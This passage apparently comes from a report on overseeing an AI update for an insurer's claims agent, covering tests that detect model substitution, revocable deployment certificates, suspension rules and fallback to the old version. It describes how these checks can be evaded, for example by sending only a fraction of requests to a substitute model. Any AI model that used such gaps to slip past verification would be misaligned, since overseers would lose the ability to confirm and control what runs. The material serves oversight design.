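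Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that needs only the model's answers. The tester sends 20–25 prompts to a trusted copy and to the service, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The tester then calculates

distance = average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

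If both samples come from the same model, the distance should be near zero. The tester can find out how large a distance could arise by chance by shuffling the answers between the samples many times and recalculating the distance each time.

The test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation or a hidden watermark in the text, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues applied it, at a cost of less than a dollar per test, to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

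Fable 5.1's weights are not public, so the approver has no trusted copy. It can instead collect answers from the service on the day of approval and compare later answers with them. This can reveal a later change, but it can't show that the service ran the right model that day. If the insurer ran the test daily with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get about 18 false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

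The test is weaker when a service sends only some requests to a substitute model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when a substitute supplied a fifth of the answers, the chance of detection fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Differences in the software that runs a model can also cause false results. More recent papers address some of these problems. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only one answer to each ordinary prompt and allows for legitimate differences in how a service runs the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates the share of requests that go to a substitute.

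For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses, and it distinguished the checkpoints in all 630 pairs tested. But Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CertClaim* that *AgentProv* also wrongly flagged 20% of honest services using default settings. The test by Gao and colleagues flagged an honest service every time the service switched off the model's reasoning mode. Collecting more data makes this kind of error more likely, because the test becomes better at detecting permitted changes.

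Lu and colleagues solve this by listing the permitted configurations in advance. They run coding tasks under each one and compare the results with the service's working steps, usage and answers to test questions. They reject the provider's claim only if no single permitted configuration explains all the evidence. For one model, comparing their own measurements with only the default configuration produced false accusations in 69% of honest cases, compared with 1.4% when they used all nine permitted configurations. At a false-accusation rate of 1%, the full method detected 97% of substitutes on average. It was weakest on models made by merging the claimed model with a closely related one.

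An approver should put only approved configurations on this list. A developer may regard a switch to shorter reasoning as routine, but the insurer has to report such a switch in the claims agent. The method also relies on the developer's service for reference data on closed models. If the developer replaced the model there, new reference data would come from the replacement, so the approver has to keep the original data.

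Stronger checks need the developer's help. Special hardware can certify which software is running, and cryptographic methods can tie each answer to a particular computation. The cryptographic methods have been slow. Gao and colleagues cite one from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. An approver, unlike an ordinary customer, can make such checks a condition of approval.

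### Who can suspend an approval

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate that works as a revocable licence. The certificate records where, for what purpose and under what conditions a system may operate, when the licence expires and whether it is still valid. It also contains a hash of the evidence behind the decision. A hospital or port could check the certificate automatically before letting the system run.

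The issuer can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, or if the evidence proves wrong or incomplete, the system changes beyond its approved scope, or a regulator changes the required standards. Saparning would let regulators, infrastructure operators and liability insurers each end an authorisation, and would publish every revocation in a shared log. The design has not been trialled, and it doesn't specify how much evidence justifies a suspension or how a suspended system returns to service, so an approver would have to decide both.

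For the claims agent, the rules could look like this:

| Who can act | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software or the insurer's duty staff | A runaway error, an unregistered prompt, or two failed identity checks in a row | The new version stops paying immediately |
| The insurer's risk manager | One serious error in the new version's first 1,000 claims, or eight in a later month of 30,000 claims | The new version returns to human review |
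| The approver | False evidence, an unreported change, or a serious incident at another company using the same model | The approval is suspended until the insurer resolves the problem |

The risk manager's limits depend on how often errors would occur by chance. An agent that exactly meets the target of 1 serious error in 10,000 claims has about a 10% chance of making one in its first 1,000 claims and a 50% chance within 7,000. An error in the first 1,000 is a reason for concern, but one after several thousand is not surprising. In a month of 30,000 claims, the agent should make about three serious errors. It has about a 1% chance of making eight or more, compared with 98% for an agent with five times the target error rate.

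Stopping payments needs less evidence than revoking the approval, because the insurer can resume them within hours if the alarm was false. If the alarm was real and the developer fixes the fault, the corrected agent is a new version, so it should go back to human review.

### Whether the old version is a safe fallback

When the new version stops, something else has to handle 1,000 payments a day. Fable 5 is the obvious choice because it has a clean record and staff know how it behaves. OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update within a day or so because it still had the previous version. The insurer needs a contract that keeps Fable 5 available until Fable 5.1 has full approval, and the approver has to keep the old approval in reserve until then.

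The old version may be less safe now than when it was last in service. If the insurer updated the agent because fraudsters had discovered a forgery that Fable 5 accepts, going back to Fable 5 would let them use it again. Prompts, tools and price data may also have changed since the switch, so the insurer has to restore the whole approved configuration and not just the model. If the failure came from something both versions share, such as a faulty repair-cost database, changing the model won't help.

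The insurer can reduce this uncertainty by leaving Fable 5 to decide 5% of claims during the rollout. That is too few to measure a rate near 1 in 10,000, but it keeps the old configuration in working order. If fraudsters began using a forgery in 1 of every 500 claims, Fable 5 would accept one about every ten days, and staff who investigated its payments promptly would learn of the weakness before they needed to fall back on it.

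If neither version is safe, staff have to review the claims. If they can review 400 a day, the backlog would grow by 600 a day, or 6,000 in ten days, so the insurer needs a plan for extra staff and for deciding which customers can wait.

Withdrawing a version also doesn't recover the money it has already paid out. The insurer can use its logs to find every claim the withdrawn version paid and run those claims through Fable 5. Staff can first review the claims that Fable 5 would have referred to them, then check a random sample of the rest for faults that both versions share.
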